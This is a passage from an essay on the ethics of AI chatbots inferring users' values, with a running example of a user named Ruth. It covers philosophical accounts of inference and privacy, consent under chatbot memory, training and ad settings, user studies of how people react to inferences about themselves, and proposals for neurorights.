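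The scope of the principle depends heavily on what counts as obtaining information legitimately, which Mainz deliberately leaves open. Mainz concedes that companies obtain much of their data illegitimately, and the principle doesn't cover inferences from such data. Facebook, for example, asked users to import their phone contacts and so collected details of people who had never agreed to it. Mainz also allows that if Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what Smith would unwittingly reveal, Tom might have obtained the information by deception. For the same reason, the principle might not cover a company that designed a friendly chatbot to coax revealing remarks out of its users.

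The weakest premise is that drawing a conclusion is always legitimate, since critics of unconsented inference deny this. Holding something legitimately doesn't usually permit every use of it. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, give the example of a neighbor who has a key so that he can water the garden. If he also swims in the pool against the owner's wishes, he violates the owner's rights, even though he has the key legitimately. A defense of the Inference Principle must therefore explain why inferring differs from swimming in the pool.

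### A duty not to think

Mainz argues that inferring things about someone doesn't violate their right to privacy, because inferring is a kind of thinking and, on the usual view, thoughts alone don't violate rights. People also make inferences about each other all the time. They notice a colleague's new clothes and guess that he is in a new relationship, or infer a person's politics from her friends' politics. If such guesses violated privacy, nearly everyone would be violating it constantly.

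A duty not to infer would also have strange consequences. Suppose Tim knows what pickup trucks reveal about their owners, and knows he couldn't stop himself from drawing the conclusion about Jones. To respect Jones's privacy, he would have to look away whenever Jones drove home and cover his ears when Jones talked about the truck. If he lacked the reasoning skills to make the inference, he might even have to avoid taking a logic course.

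These are good objections to policing what neighbors think, but they are a much weaker defense of a company that profiles people. Tim can't help drawing conclusions, whereas a company has to decide to build a profiling system, run it and store the results. It could read and answer Ruth's messages without profiling her.

Mainz argues that the principle holds for machines even if thoughts can wrong people, because the computer makes the inference and its user only reads the result. But that also removes the main reason for leniency, since running a program is an act, and a right against it would not require anyone to control their thoughts.

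Mainz thinks that neither the number of people Facebook makes inferences about nor the accuracy of those inferences makes a principled difference. The online essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* gives a reason to doubt this. It predicts that widely available AI will change what privacy people can expect, because it allows far more information to be recorded, processed and interpreted. People have long been able to speak freely partly because few listeners had the time to analyze what they said. Unlike a friend's guesses about Ruth, automatic profiling of every user removes that protection.

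### What people meant to disclose

Rumbold and Wilson reject the Inference Principle because they think people can only waive a right on purpose. Someone who absentmindedly leaves her keys in her car hasn't given the car away. In their main example, an actress, Annabel, posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare genetic disorder she wants to hide. A researcher, Brian, works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her right to privacy, even though she published the data herself.

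They accept that their view also applies to inferences that nobody publishes. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party, knew that she was hiding something about her health, and set out to deduce it from her stories, he would infringe her right just by trying. They soften this conclusion in several ways:

- The duty not to infer lapses when a person can't help it. Anyone who tastes a friend's cooking may realize at once that he didn't spend the summer training as a chef.
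- The duty covers only information that one has reason to think the other person wanted to keep private.
- Infringing a right is sometimes justified. A detective may look into a suspect's private life, and a brother may tell the family that his sister has lost her job so that they can support her.

Mainz replies that people can waive rights unintentionally. If consent is an act of communication, it depends on what someone's words or actions conveyed, which may differ from what she intended. But it isn't obvious that Ruth's messages conveyed the permission the company needs. She invited the chatbot to weigh her priorities when she asked which job was better, but not obviously to keep a rating of her respect for tradition.

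Mainz also thinks Rumbold and Wilson's view would require Tim to look away from Jones's truck. They can answer that a duty lapses when it would be unreasonably burdensome to keep, although they admit this limit is vague. The vagueness matters less for a company that could switch off a feature.

Rumbold and Wilson make an exception to the right to privacy for judgments of character, such as whether someone is wise or morally upstanding, because they think the community makes these judgments and they aren't private facts that a person holds. "Ruth neglects her parents" is a judgment of this kind, whereas "Ruth cares little about tradition" describes what she herself considers important, which she can share with some people and not others. Most of a value profile is therefore closer to private information than to a judgment of character, though a reader may well take a low benevolence score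 as a judgment of character.

Whether an inference wrongs someone also depends on what it is about. In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar that scanned the public tweets of people a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. The charity didn't tell the people whose tweets it scanned. It argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but many people reacted angrily, and it took the app offline for good nine days after the launch. Rumbold and Wilson think detecting suicidal thoughts in this way violates privacy, while detecting flu from people's tweets about their symptoms probably doesn't, because few people hide the flu.

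By the same reasoning, different parts of Ruth's profile deserve different treatment. She would probably tell anyone who asked that she cares about nature. But she asked for a kind way to tell her parents she would miss the festival, which is good reason to think she wants to control who learns how little tradition means to her.

### Statistical evidence

A value profile is only probable, which might seem to make it less of an intrusion than looking in someone's diary. Munch (2021), in *Don’t Look*, a doctoral dissertation on the ethics of privacy, argues that it doesn't. A statistical inference about Ruth might look like this:

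*Most people who give up a much higher salary to stay near a sick parent put family before income.*
*Ruth gave up a much higher salary to stay near a sick parent.*
*So Ruth probably puts family before income.*

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. Munch asks why ordinary privacy violations, such as X-raying a private safe, are wrong, and whether the same reasons apply to a conclusion that is only very likely. One reason is the danger that someone will misuse the information, and a person who means to do so rarely needs to be certain. An employer who wants to avoid hiring devoted daughters can act on a high probability. Munch concludes that people have an interest in "credal privacy", protection against others becoming highly confident about their private affairs.

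This puts inferring on a par with looking, but it doesn't show that any particular inference is wrong. Reading Ruth's diary without permission would violate her privacy, so inferring the same thing with similar reliability might too. Mainz would reply that the diary reader obtained the information illegitimately, while the chatbot company did not. The dispute is therefore about whether the wrong lies in how someone learns something or in what they end up knowing. Current profiles are also much less reliable than a diary, as the many errors in Yun and colleagues' study showed.

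Munch goes further and argues that privacy sometimes requires people to suspend judgment about each other's private affairs. This argument depends on contested claims about how far people can control their beliefs, and Munch acknowledges that a follower of Thomson could treat its conclusion as a reason to reject it. Munch also proposes an inquiry account, which avoids the problem. On this account, privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry. This would explain how a US surveillance program could violate people's rights by collecting their data, even though officials never examined most of it. It would also allow Ruth to object to a profile that no one has read.

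### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Some philosophers think people can wrong each other purely by what they believe. They call this doxastic wronging. *Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Basu, 2018) starts from the fact that people care what others think of them. When someone's family believes the worst of her, she may feel they owe her an apology for the belief as well as for anything they did.

In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre argue that a belief alone cannot wrong someone. They describe a recovering drinker who drinks no alcohol at a reception, but a colleague spills wine on his sleeve. At home, his partner smells it and believes that he is drinking again. The belief itself hurts him, before his partner says or does anything. Enoch and Spectre deny that it wrongs him. He might be hurt for another reason, for example because his partner spent the evening dwelling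 on the worst possibility, which a loving partner shouldn't do.

Basu's view applies to accurate inferences too. In *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018), Basu discusses the "supposedly rational racist", whose beliefs are supported by evidence that an unjust world has produced. Similarly, if many women put care for their parents before their careers because their families expect it, a model could use Ruth's sex as evidence that she lacks ambition. She could reasonably resent that inference even if the statistics supported it.

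*How can beliefs wrong* (2020) sets out a dilemma for such views. If it can be morally wrong to hold a belief that the evidence supports, people can have a reason against the belief that has nothing to do with whether it is true. If only beliefs that the evidence doesn't support can be morally wrong, morality seems to add nothing to the ordinary rules of good reasoning. Someone who accepted the second option could criticize a profile of Ruth only for carelessness.

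Doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone, is harder to apply to machines. Whether a chatbot believes anything is disputed, and its profile of a person may consist of ratings and probabilities. Some critics of the idea argue that if beliefs can wrong people, degrees of confidence should be able to as well, which would bring morality into constant conflict with sound estimates of probability. The idea therefore explains why a stereotyped inference can be insulting once a person believes it, but it is a weak basis for objecting to every profile on a server.

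### A test with three conditions

Pan (2016), in *Get to Know Me*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, takes a more practical approach. Pan asks three questions about an inference and counts it as harmful only if the answer to all of them is yes:

1. Does it rely on a correlation that a reasonable person wouldn't expect?
2. Is the conclusion more sensitive than the data used to reach it?
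3. Does drawing the conclusion breach contextual integrity, meaning that asking the person for it directly would have broken the norms of the setting?

Pan treats conclusions about what someone is like as more sensitive than single measurements or records of behavior. For example, a household's pattern of electricity use can reveal its daily routine and income, while one meter reading reveals little. If Netflix inferred a customer's sexual orientation from her film ratings, the answer to all three questions would be yes. A hospital that calculates a patient's risk of diabetes does no harm, because it could properly have asked about the patient's health.

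Asking whether someone could reasonably request the information directly works well as a test for values. A chatbot helping Ruth choose a job can reasonably ask how much money matters to her, but her manager can't reasonably ask whether she still keeps her parents' religious customs.

The other conditions count too many inferences as harmless. If someone turns down a fortune so that they can restore wetlands, anyone would expect them to care about nature, so that inference is harmless by Pan's test, whoever makes it. So is a manager's obvious inference about Ruth's religion from her message about the festival. The comparison of sensitivity is also a problem, because Ruth's messages about her father's stroke were already sensitive. A conclusion drawn from them might not count as more sensitive, and she would then have less protection because she had confided more. As people learn what models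 can infer, fewer correlations will be unexpected, so the test will protect them less even if the inferences are just as unwelcome.

### Three complaints about autonomy

Ruth could also complain that the profile reduces her autonomy. This could mean several things, which don't stand or fall together.

Ruth might have lost control over how she presents herself. Rumbold and Wilson base their discussion on the philosopher Andrei Marmor's view that privacy protects a reasonable measure of this control, including the ability to show different sides of oneself to different people. Nobody is entitled to complete control, since that would allow people to deceive others about themselves at will. But someone who combined Ruth's chats with her boss, her parents and her friends could learn about sides of her that she had kept separate.

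This complaint is strongest when someone else sees the profile. Register and colleagues suggest that some of privacy's value as an end in itself may be at stake only when another subject observes someone. On this view, recording by a camera or tracking software matters because of what people or institutions later do with the data. If no one ever opens Ruth's profile, it hasn't changed anyone's view of her, although she still can't decide who will see it.

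Ruth might also have less freedom to form her values unobserved. Pan compares large-scale data analysis to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because an unseen guard might be watching and judging them. People need to try out roles and abandon them without a record of each attempt. Ruth may not know yet whether she missed the festival because she was starting to break with tradition or because she was having a bad month. If she expects the chatbot to rate her, she may avoid discussing it.

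Merely suspecting an inference can cause this harm, even if the inference is wrong or was never made. A perfectly secret profile would leave Ruth's behavior unchanged, but Pan points out that secrecy makes the problem worse overall. When people can't tell which data lead to which conclusions, anything they do might reveal something.

Finally, the profile might make Ruth easier to steer. Someone who knows what she cares about can choose arguments that appeal to those values, though experiments haven't yet shown how much a value profile adds to persuasion. If nobody uses the profile, her complaint is only that she is vulnerable. Mainz would add that any wrong lies in the manipulation, not in the inference.

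| Complaint | Inference never used | Accurate inference | Wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over self-presentation | Strong only if a person sees it | Remains | Remains, and she is also misrepresented |
| Room to form values | Remains if she knows or suspects | Remains | Remains |
| Exposure to steering | A risk only | Strongest | Weaker, because the appeals may miss |

Philosophers disagree about whether an inaccurate inference violates privacy. Pan holds that an inference must be accurate to reveal private information, and Mainz finds it strange that a false belief could violate someone's right to privacy. If they are right, Ruth is still wronged when an employer acts on a false profile of her, but the wrong is closer to defamation or unfair treatment than to a violation of privacy.

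### The case for inferring without consent

People can't always state their values, and their answers can depend on how someone asks. A rule that allowed systems to use only stated values would best serve people who are good at describing themselves.

An assistant that understands its user should also serve her better. If a chatbot did not infer how Ruth weighs salary against her father's care, it would have to advise her using someone else's priorities. The argument is strong in principle, but researchers have not yet shown that advice based on value profiles leaves people better off.

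Some inferences protect other people. If a man's questions about tracking his former partner's phone suggest that he wants to control her, a chatbot should refuse to help, and asking his permission to draw that conclusion would defeat the purpose of protecting her. Professional duties can also require inferences. Mainz notes that a doctor with a duty to treat a patient also has a duty to form a belief about what is wrong with the patient.

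These arguments do not justify keeping a permanent profile. The chatbot can refuse to help the man without recording how much he values power. It can also interpret Ruth's question about jobs within their conversation, or ask her how much the salary matters. Inferring someone's values without asking is easiest to defend when asking would be useless or dangerous, or when the person has plainly invited the inference. Good intentions are not enough. The Radar app was meant to prevent suicides, but it sent conclusions about people's mental health to others without those people's knowledge.

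### Four ways of inferring Ruth's values

Suppose first that Ruth tells a friend about the job offers and her father, and the friend concludes that she puts her family before money. Nearly every argument above permits this. The friend could hardly avoid the thought, and Ruth can see how her friend reacts and correct any misunderstanding. Ruth would have a complaint only in unusual cases, such as when the friend relied on a demeaning stereotype or set out to deduce something Ruth was plainly trying to hide.

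Her employer is in a different position. Suppose the wetlands company runs its employees' messages through a model, and her manager reads that she cares little about achievement. If the company holds the messages legitimately, the Inference Principle implies that the inference doesn't violate her privacy and that only what the manager does next could wrong her. Rumbold and Wilson's view is more convincing here. The company has good reason to think that its employees don't want such profiles, and it can easily do without them. She also loses control over how she presents herself to someone whose opinion affects her career. These objections apply even if the manager never acts on the rating.

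The chatbot that infers her values and uses them only to help her is the hardest case. She asked for advice that depends on her priorities, so an inference about how much she values salary and family fits the setting and probably doesn't wrong her. A lasting profile that also covers tradition is harder to justify, because she never asked for help in deciding how much tradition should matter to her. Even if the company never misused the profile, it would be judging her on a question she may not have settled, and a new owner could use the profile for other purposes, as could the same company if it changed its policy. She has a moderate complaint about the profile. The company could largely answer it by telling her about the profile and letting her delete it, provided that people can consent to such inferences at all.

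If the chatbot's owner sells the profile, the Inference Principle offers no defense, because it covers only drawing conclusions, not passing them on. The sale takes information out of the setting in which Ruth shared her messages and gives it to buyers who may want to steer her. Munch also gives a reason to think the wrong can begin before the sale. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man buys rat poison to poison his wife. Buying rat poison is harmless in itself, but his purchase is wrong because it is a step in his plan. By this reasoning, if two companies ran the same software on Ruth's messages and only one meant to sell the results, that company would wrong her as soon as it ran the software.

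## Whether people can consent to inferences they cannot foresee

A company could address much of Ruth's complaint about her profile by asking her permission before building it, but she would have to decide before anyone knew what the profile would contain. Valid consent must be informed, voluntary, specific and revocable, and inferring values makes each condition harder to meet.

### What people can foresee

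If Ruth can't tell what her messages reveal, she may not understand what she permits by sending them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people anticipate what a language model can infer from text. (PII, or personally identifiable information, includes names and phone numbers.) They showed 240 US adults four short synthetic comments each and asked how likely a model was to infer the writer's age, occupation, relationship status and five other traits. Each comment revealed one of these eight traits.

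Participants rated the revealed trait as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. They often expected the model to infer traits that it couldn't. Daily chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

The researchers then told participants which trait each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, while ChatGPT succeeded with half of the comments. One comment mentioned driving people around, and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving. Participants mostly reworded the text, which tended to work less well than replacing a specific detail with a general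 one.

The participants knew the study was about privacy, which may have made them more alert than usual, but they were judging strangers' comments rather than their own. None of the traits was a value. Values might be easier to foresee because people often state them outright, or harder because a model can combine small clues from months of messages.

Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026), in *From Defense to Advocacy*, think the problem lies in notice and consent itself, the practice by which a company describes its data collection and users accept or refuse. They use the Johari Window, a psychological model from 1955 that sorts facts about a person by who knows them:

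| | Ruth knows | Ruth doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **The company knows** | Arena | Blind Spot |
| **The company doesn't know** | Façade | Unknown |

Notice and consent give Ruth some control over which of the things she knows about herself are shared with others. AI inference lets a company learn things about her that neither of them knew, while she remains unaware of them. The company can do this with data it already has, without asking her anything new.

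Wei and colleagues' Blind Spot covers two kinds of ignorance. They cite the story of the US retailer Target, which sent a customer coupons for maternity products before her family knew she was pregnant. The customer presumably knew about the pregnancy but not that Target had inferred it. Similarly, Ruth may know that she cares little for tradition without knowing that the chatbot has concluded this, and the company could simply tell her. But no notice could warn her in advance about a priority she hasn't yet recognized in herself.

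Consent doesn't normally require people to know the result beforehand. A patient can agree to a blood test without knowing the result, as long as she knows what the lab will test for, why, and who will see the results. A company could tell Ruth that it will use her chats to estimate how strongly she holds each of the 19 Schwartz values, and that only the chatbot will use the scores, to adjust its advice. Her consent could then be informed even if she couldn't predict her score for tradition.

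Informed consent works only if the system draws a known set of conclusions. The general user models built by Shaikh and colleagues can generate almost any statement about a person. Someone who agrees to one can't foresee everything it will infer, just as someone who lets a laboratory keep a blood sample can't foresee every test it will later run.

### Whether people are free to refuse

Consent must also be voluntary. Ruth can usually choose another chatbot for private use, though refusing may disadvantage her. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 of that year it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalize the posts and ads they saw. Users could adjust their ads through existing controls, but Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to keep chats from influencing ads was to stop using Meta AI. Hayden Davis, a legal fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center,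 told The Record that the lack of an opt-out raised questions about knowledge and consent.

ChatGPT's free users have more options. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they can refuse personalized ads, pay for a plan without ads, or choose a free version without ads that allows fewer messages and may lack tools such as image generation. People who reach its message limit may see a banner offering to turn the ads back on. The lower limit puts more pressure on people who rely on the chatbot and can't afford a subscription, though it isn't coercion, since someone has to pay for a free service.

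Refusing is harder at work. Suppose the wetlands company gives all its staff a chatbot and expects them to use it. Ruth might click "I agree" because she doesn't want to seem difficult, so her click would be weak evidence that she wanted a profile. Employers also control some of the settings. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that in workplace accounts for the chatbot Claude, an owner can't view an employee's individual memories, but administrators can export them. They can also export "incognito" chats, which Ruth might assume were hidden from her employer.

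Students are in a similar position if a teacher sets an assignment that requires a chatbot. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that the company doesn't train its models on chats from education accounts by default, so students using those accounts don't have to refuse that use of their chats. A school could make refusal easier by offering an equivalent assignment that doesn't involve a personalized system.

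Children may not understand what they are agreeing to, so adults often decide for them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that parents can manage memory settings for a linked teenager's account. This may protect teenagers from the company, but not from their parents. For example, a teenager who doubts her family's religion may most want to hide her doubts from the parents who consent for her.

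Protecting children can require inferring things about people without their consent. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies these accounts partly by estimating users' ages from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss. Making this estimate optional would defeat its purpose, because children could decline it.

### What the settings let users refuse

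Specific consent to one use of a chat doesn't extend to another. In late 2026, the leading chatbots had separate settings for memory and training. The table shows what individual users could refuse, according to the companies' help pages, including Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| Chatbot | Memory | Training |
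|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Users can turn it off and correct or delete entries | On by default; users can turn it off, but OpenAI may still train on a conversation if they rate an answer in it |
| Gemini | Users can turn it off and edit or delete a summary | Users can turn it off but lose some connected apps; Google may still use chats linked to feedback |
| Claude | On by default; users can turn it off and edit or delete entries | Users can turn it off, but Anthropic may still use flagged chats for safety work |

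ChatGPT users who refused personalized ads still saw ads based on their current conversation. If they allowed personalization, OpenAI could also use their past chats and memories to choose ads, though it didn't share these with advertisers. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before personalized ads began, but it doesn't specify where. Google said that it didn't use Gemini chats to show ads and promised to tell users clearly if that changed.

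None of these help pages describes a setting that would let the chatbot remember facts without drawing conclusions from them. If Ruth wants it to remember her father's stroke, she can't refuse the inference that she puts family before income. She can only delete the inference later, if she finds it.

Claude gives users a more specific choice about sensitive subjects, such as religious beliefs and politics. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude doesn't store these unless the user turns on a setting for them, and it then shows a notice each time it saves such information. Leaving the setting off might keep Ruth's missed festival out of Claude's memory, but probably not a conclusion that she cares little about wealth. By contrast, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalize its answers when memory is on, according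 to Google's notice.

Default settings determine whether a company can train on the chats of people who never open the settings. Anthropic once trained Claude on users' chats only if they had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that the company changed its policy in August 2025 so that it could use chats unless users opted out. A user who leaves such a setting on may approve of it or may never have seen it.

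### What withdrawal undoes

Suppose Ruth changes her mind in June. By then the company may hold her messages, facts it saved from them and conclusions it drew about her, and deleting one may leave the others. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns it back on. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT mentions the information less often but keeps its source.

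She also needs to know what there is to delete. ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some details, including any "unsuitable for the summary". In Claude, deleting a chat leaves behind the memories made from it, but a reset permanently deletes all of them. If human reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if she deletes it, although it disconnects the chat from her account.

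Withdrawing consent has even less effect on trained models. If a Claude user opts out of training, Anthropic stops using her stored chats in future training runs, but they remain part of runs that have already started and of finished models. Training slightly adjusts an enormous set of numbers in response to each text, so a finished model has no separate entry for her chats that an engineer could delete. The surest way to remove their influence would be to retrain the model without them.

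This doesn't necessarily make her consent irrevocable. The company must stop using her profile, but a model trained on her chats may have learned only a general pattern, for example that people who skip religious festivals often rate tradition low. A model can also memorize particular passages, which is a more serious problem for someone who wants to withdraw consent.

She also can't make other people forget an inference about her. If her manager has read that she cares little about achievement, deleting the profile won't change his impression of her. This is a reason to set stricter permission rules for sharing an inference than for storing it.

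### When a few people's consent is enough

A company can also use general patterns to profile people who refused to contribute any data. In 2014, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority". If enough people disclose both an observable trait and a hidden one, an analyst can infer the hidden trait in everyone else who has the observable one.

Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users fill in the Portrait Values Questionnaire and let the company compare their answers with their chats. Ruth is among the 9,000 who refuse.

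| Volunteers | Number | Rate tradition below their own average |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for help with an apology for missing a religious festival | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Did not | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

Without looking at Ruth's messages, the company could only estimate a 56% chance that she rated tradition low. Her request in March raises this to 80%. If she had volunteered and had also rated tradition low, the figure for the festival group would be 161 out of 201, or 80.1%. Her refusal therefore makes almost no difference to what the company can conclude about her. Even with only 50 volunteers in the festival group, the margin of error on the 80% would be about 11 percentage points.

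The estimate could still be wrong for people who refused, because they may differ from the volunteers. For example, someone who guards her privacy might have skipped the festival for other reasons. But the company might use the estimate anyway, and Ruth wouldn't know it needed correcting.

In this example, the company can make the inference only by applying the pattern to her own message. Refusing to supply data for the pattern does little to protect her, but refusing to let the company apply it to her would work if the company complied. Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument therefore weakens consent given when data is collected more than consent given when an inference is made. Neither refusal protects her from outsiders who apply the same pattern to her public posts, because they have no reason to ask her.

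### People who never used the system

Ruth's brother has never used her chatbot. She told it that he lives abroad, that they disagree about their father's care and that he offered money instead of visiting. The chatbot could infer that he puts his career before his family, although it has only her account of the dispute.

Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer, calls such cases "personalization by proxy" in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In one example, a smart home assistant detects that a user's spouse comes home late every night and starts recommending supplements for insomnia. In another, a woman shares health data from a wearable device, which helps a model identify a raised cancer risk in her postal area. Insurers could then screen her neighbor more closely, although he never used the device or received a privacy notice.

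Notice and consent depend on some contact between the company and the person. The company can't ask the brother's permission unless it knows who he is and how to reach him, and finding out would mean collecting more information about him. Dickey suggests that companies design systems to avoid such inferences or reduce their effects, for example by keeping conclusions at the level of groups. That wouldn't help the neighbor, who is affected by a conclusion about a whole postal area.

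Some companies rely on their users to get other people's consent. Google, for example, asks people to get permission before including others in a live conversation with Gemini. That may be reasonable for a recording, but Ruth can't be expected to ask her brother's permission every time she needs advice about him.

A ban on all inferences about other people would make chatbots useless for most family problems. A chatbot advising a woman on how to approach her brother needs some idea of what he cares about, just as a friend would, but it doesn't need to keep a profile of him afterwards. Value Faces, for example, rated only the person who had uploaded the chats.

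### How people react to inferences about themselves

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* tested how people respond when they see what a model can infer about them. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool called the Reflective Layer, based on Shaikh and colleagues' general user models, and recruited 18 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT. The tool extracted facts from each participant's ChatGPT history, drew further conclusions from those facts, and linked each conclusion to the messages it was based on.

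The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the one it ranked most sensitive among the rest. One participant had only a single inference about relationships, so the study covered 215 inferences rather than 216. Participants rated each inference on five-point scales and then discussed in interviews what they would allow.

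Participants were more curious than upset. They rated their comfort at about 4 out of 5 on average and judged 77% of the inferences accurate. One compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 rated their comfort with at least one inference at 1 or 2. One of them read an inference about how she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. It brought back memories of that time and made her realize how much she had told OpenAI.

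Inferences were most uncomfortable when they were both intrusive and surprising:

| Participants' ratings | Inferences | Average comfort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The remaining inferences fell between these groups. When an inference was both surprising and intrusive, participants objected less to the system having the information than to how it could have obtained it. A company could therefore reduce some discomfort by explaining beforehand what it infers. The 12 intrusive but unsurprising inferences are too few to show how much this would help, and warning people about an intrusion doesn't make it acceptable.

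Participants didn't always welcome accurate inferences. Of the 166 they considered accurate, they rated 23 as not useful for the system to know. Some participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't want it to draw conclusions about their families. Others objected when it treated a task as a statement about themselves. One had brainstormed for a class on acting for business, and the tool listed acting as an interest.

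Comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

| Recipient and use | Average comfort (1–5) |
|---|---|
| AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to take actions for the user | 2.34 |

Participants saw the platform as a party they had chosen to deal with, unlike advertisers and other companies. Relationships were the most sensitive category, averaging 3.11 even for use by the platform, compared with 4.17 for interests. Because each question combined a recipient with a use, the study can't show which of the two mattered more. About half the participants also found the idea of tools that act on inferences too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

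A sample of 18 can reveal kinds of discomfort but not how common they are among the public. The participants were mostly young, knew AI well and had recently used ChatGPT at least 20 times, so the study left out people who avoid chatbots over privacy concerns. Each person supplied about 12 of the 215 ratings, so the ratings are less informative than ratings from 215 different people. The tool's inferences may also differ from any that ChatGPT makes, and the study did not treat values as a separate category.

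Even a large survey with the same results wouldn't establish consent, because participants rated existing inferences after reading them. Someone may be comfortable with a profile because it turned out to be flattering, just as someone may laugh about a roommate reading her diary without having given permission. A person can also validly consent to something that makes her uncomfortable. One participant felt that ChatGPT crossed personal boundaries but had decided its help with emails was worth it.

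People's comfort with an inference is still relevant to what a company should do when it hasn't asked them. If nearly everyone were happy for a chatbot to infer their interests, making this the default would go against few people's wishes. The same argument wouldn't support using inferences for advertising, or profiling people's relationships as freely as their interests. Choosing to keep an inference after reading it can count as permission to use it later, but not as permission to have made it.

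### Proposals to repair or replace consent

Monteiro and colleagues propose separate controls for making, keeping and sharing an inference. When the chatbot inferred something new, Ruth would see the evidence and could accept or reject the inference before the chatbot used it. She could later correct it, restrict its use or let it expire. Any other company would need her approval for each purpose for which it used the inference. This would make her consent far more specific than a single memory switch does.

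But reviewing everything would be tedious. If a chatbot drew five conclusions about her a week and asked three questions about each, she would face 780 decisions a year and would probably start approving them unread. Permanent preferences would save effort but ignore context. Monteiro and colleagues do not resolve this tension. She could also reject an inference only after the system had made it. To refuse in advance, she would have to rule out whole categories, such as religion or relationships, and lose inferences she would have welcomed.

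Wei and colleagues want to replace consent to data collection with "trajectory consent". A system would ask Ruth whether she wants to be modeled in a certain way based on a message, rather than whether she agrees to share it. A "privacy advocacy agent" on her own device would show her the likely conclusions before she sent the message. In their design, one AI model generates questions about her, as an attacker would, and a second tries to answer them from what she has shared.

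Such an agent could have warned Ruth that her request about the festival would reveal her low regard for tradition. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that companies might change their methods as users learn to manipulate their profiles, that people with fewer digital skills might benefit least, and that users might overestimate their control. The agent also can only guess what a company will infer, and it has to profile Ruth itself to warn her.

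Another proposal is renewable consent, which expires unless the person gives it again. Some medical biobanks already use a similar approach, called dynamic consent, and contact donors about new studies. Renewable consent suits inferences that people can't foresee, because by the second request Ruth could read what the system had concluded during the first period. It would also protect people who forgot they had given permission. However, by then refusing might mean losing months of useful personalization. People might also dismiss frequent requests without reading them.

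In *Murky Consent* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that most privacy consent is a fiction, since people rarely understand or freely choose what they accept. He would still let such consent authorize limited and provisional uses of data, but nothing more. Companies relying on it would have duties to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. Ruth's click might then let the chatbot use her values to give job advice, but not let the company sell her profile, even if the terms of service allowed it.

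A standard based on what users reasonably expect avoids treating every click as either full permission or none. Its main weakness is that courts or regulators would have to decide what users reasonably expect from a technology whose abilities keep changing. A rule designed for people who haven't read the terms could also override the choices of people who understand them and want to accept them, such as someone who knowingly trades their profile for a cheaper subscription.

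Duties of loyalty can also apply independently of consent. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty that would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them. The idea resembles Jack Balkin's proposal to treat some technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. A company bound by a duty of loyalty could not exploit Ruth's worry about her father to sell her something she didn't need, even if she had agreed to personalized advertising without foreseeing any of the company's inferences about her.

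Lina Khan and David Pozen criticize the fiduciary version, arguing that companies that earn money from advertising can't easily put users first while their managers also owe duties to shareholders. Value inference raises a further problem, because a loyal adviser has to know what her client cares about. A company could therefore cite its duty to Ruth as a reason to build a more detailed profile of her. A duty owed only to users would also leave out her brother, whose interests may conflict with hers.

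## The case for and against neurorights

A company can rewrite the terms under which it profiles Ruth, and a parliament can repeal a privacy law, so some researchers want firmer protection in the form of neurorights. Like other human rights, these would mainly bind governments, which would have to respect them and protect people from abuses by companies.

### Two lists from 2017

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four rights:

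- Cognitive liberty, in the narrow form they adopt, is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology.
- Mental privacy prevents others from obtaining information about a person's brain without permission.
- Mental integrity protects people from unauthorized and harmful changes to their neural signals, such as a hacker taking over an implant.
- Psychological continuity protects a person's identity from changes that others make without consent, even if the changes do no harm.

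The concern about identity comes partly from medicine. In one study of deep brain stimulation, which treats illnesses such as Parkinson's disease through implanted electrodes, more than half of the patients said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery.

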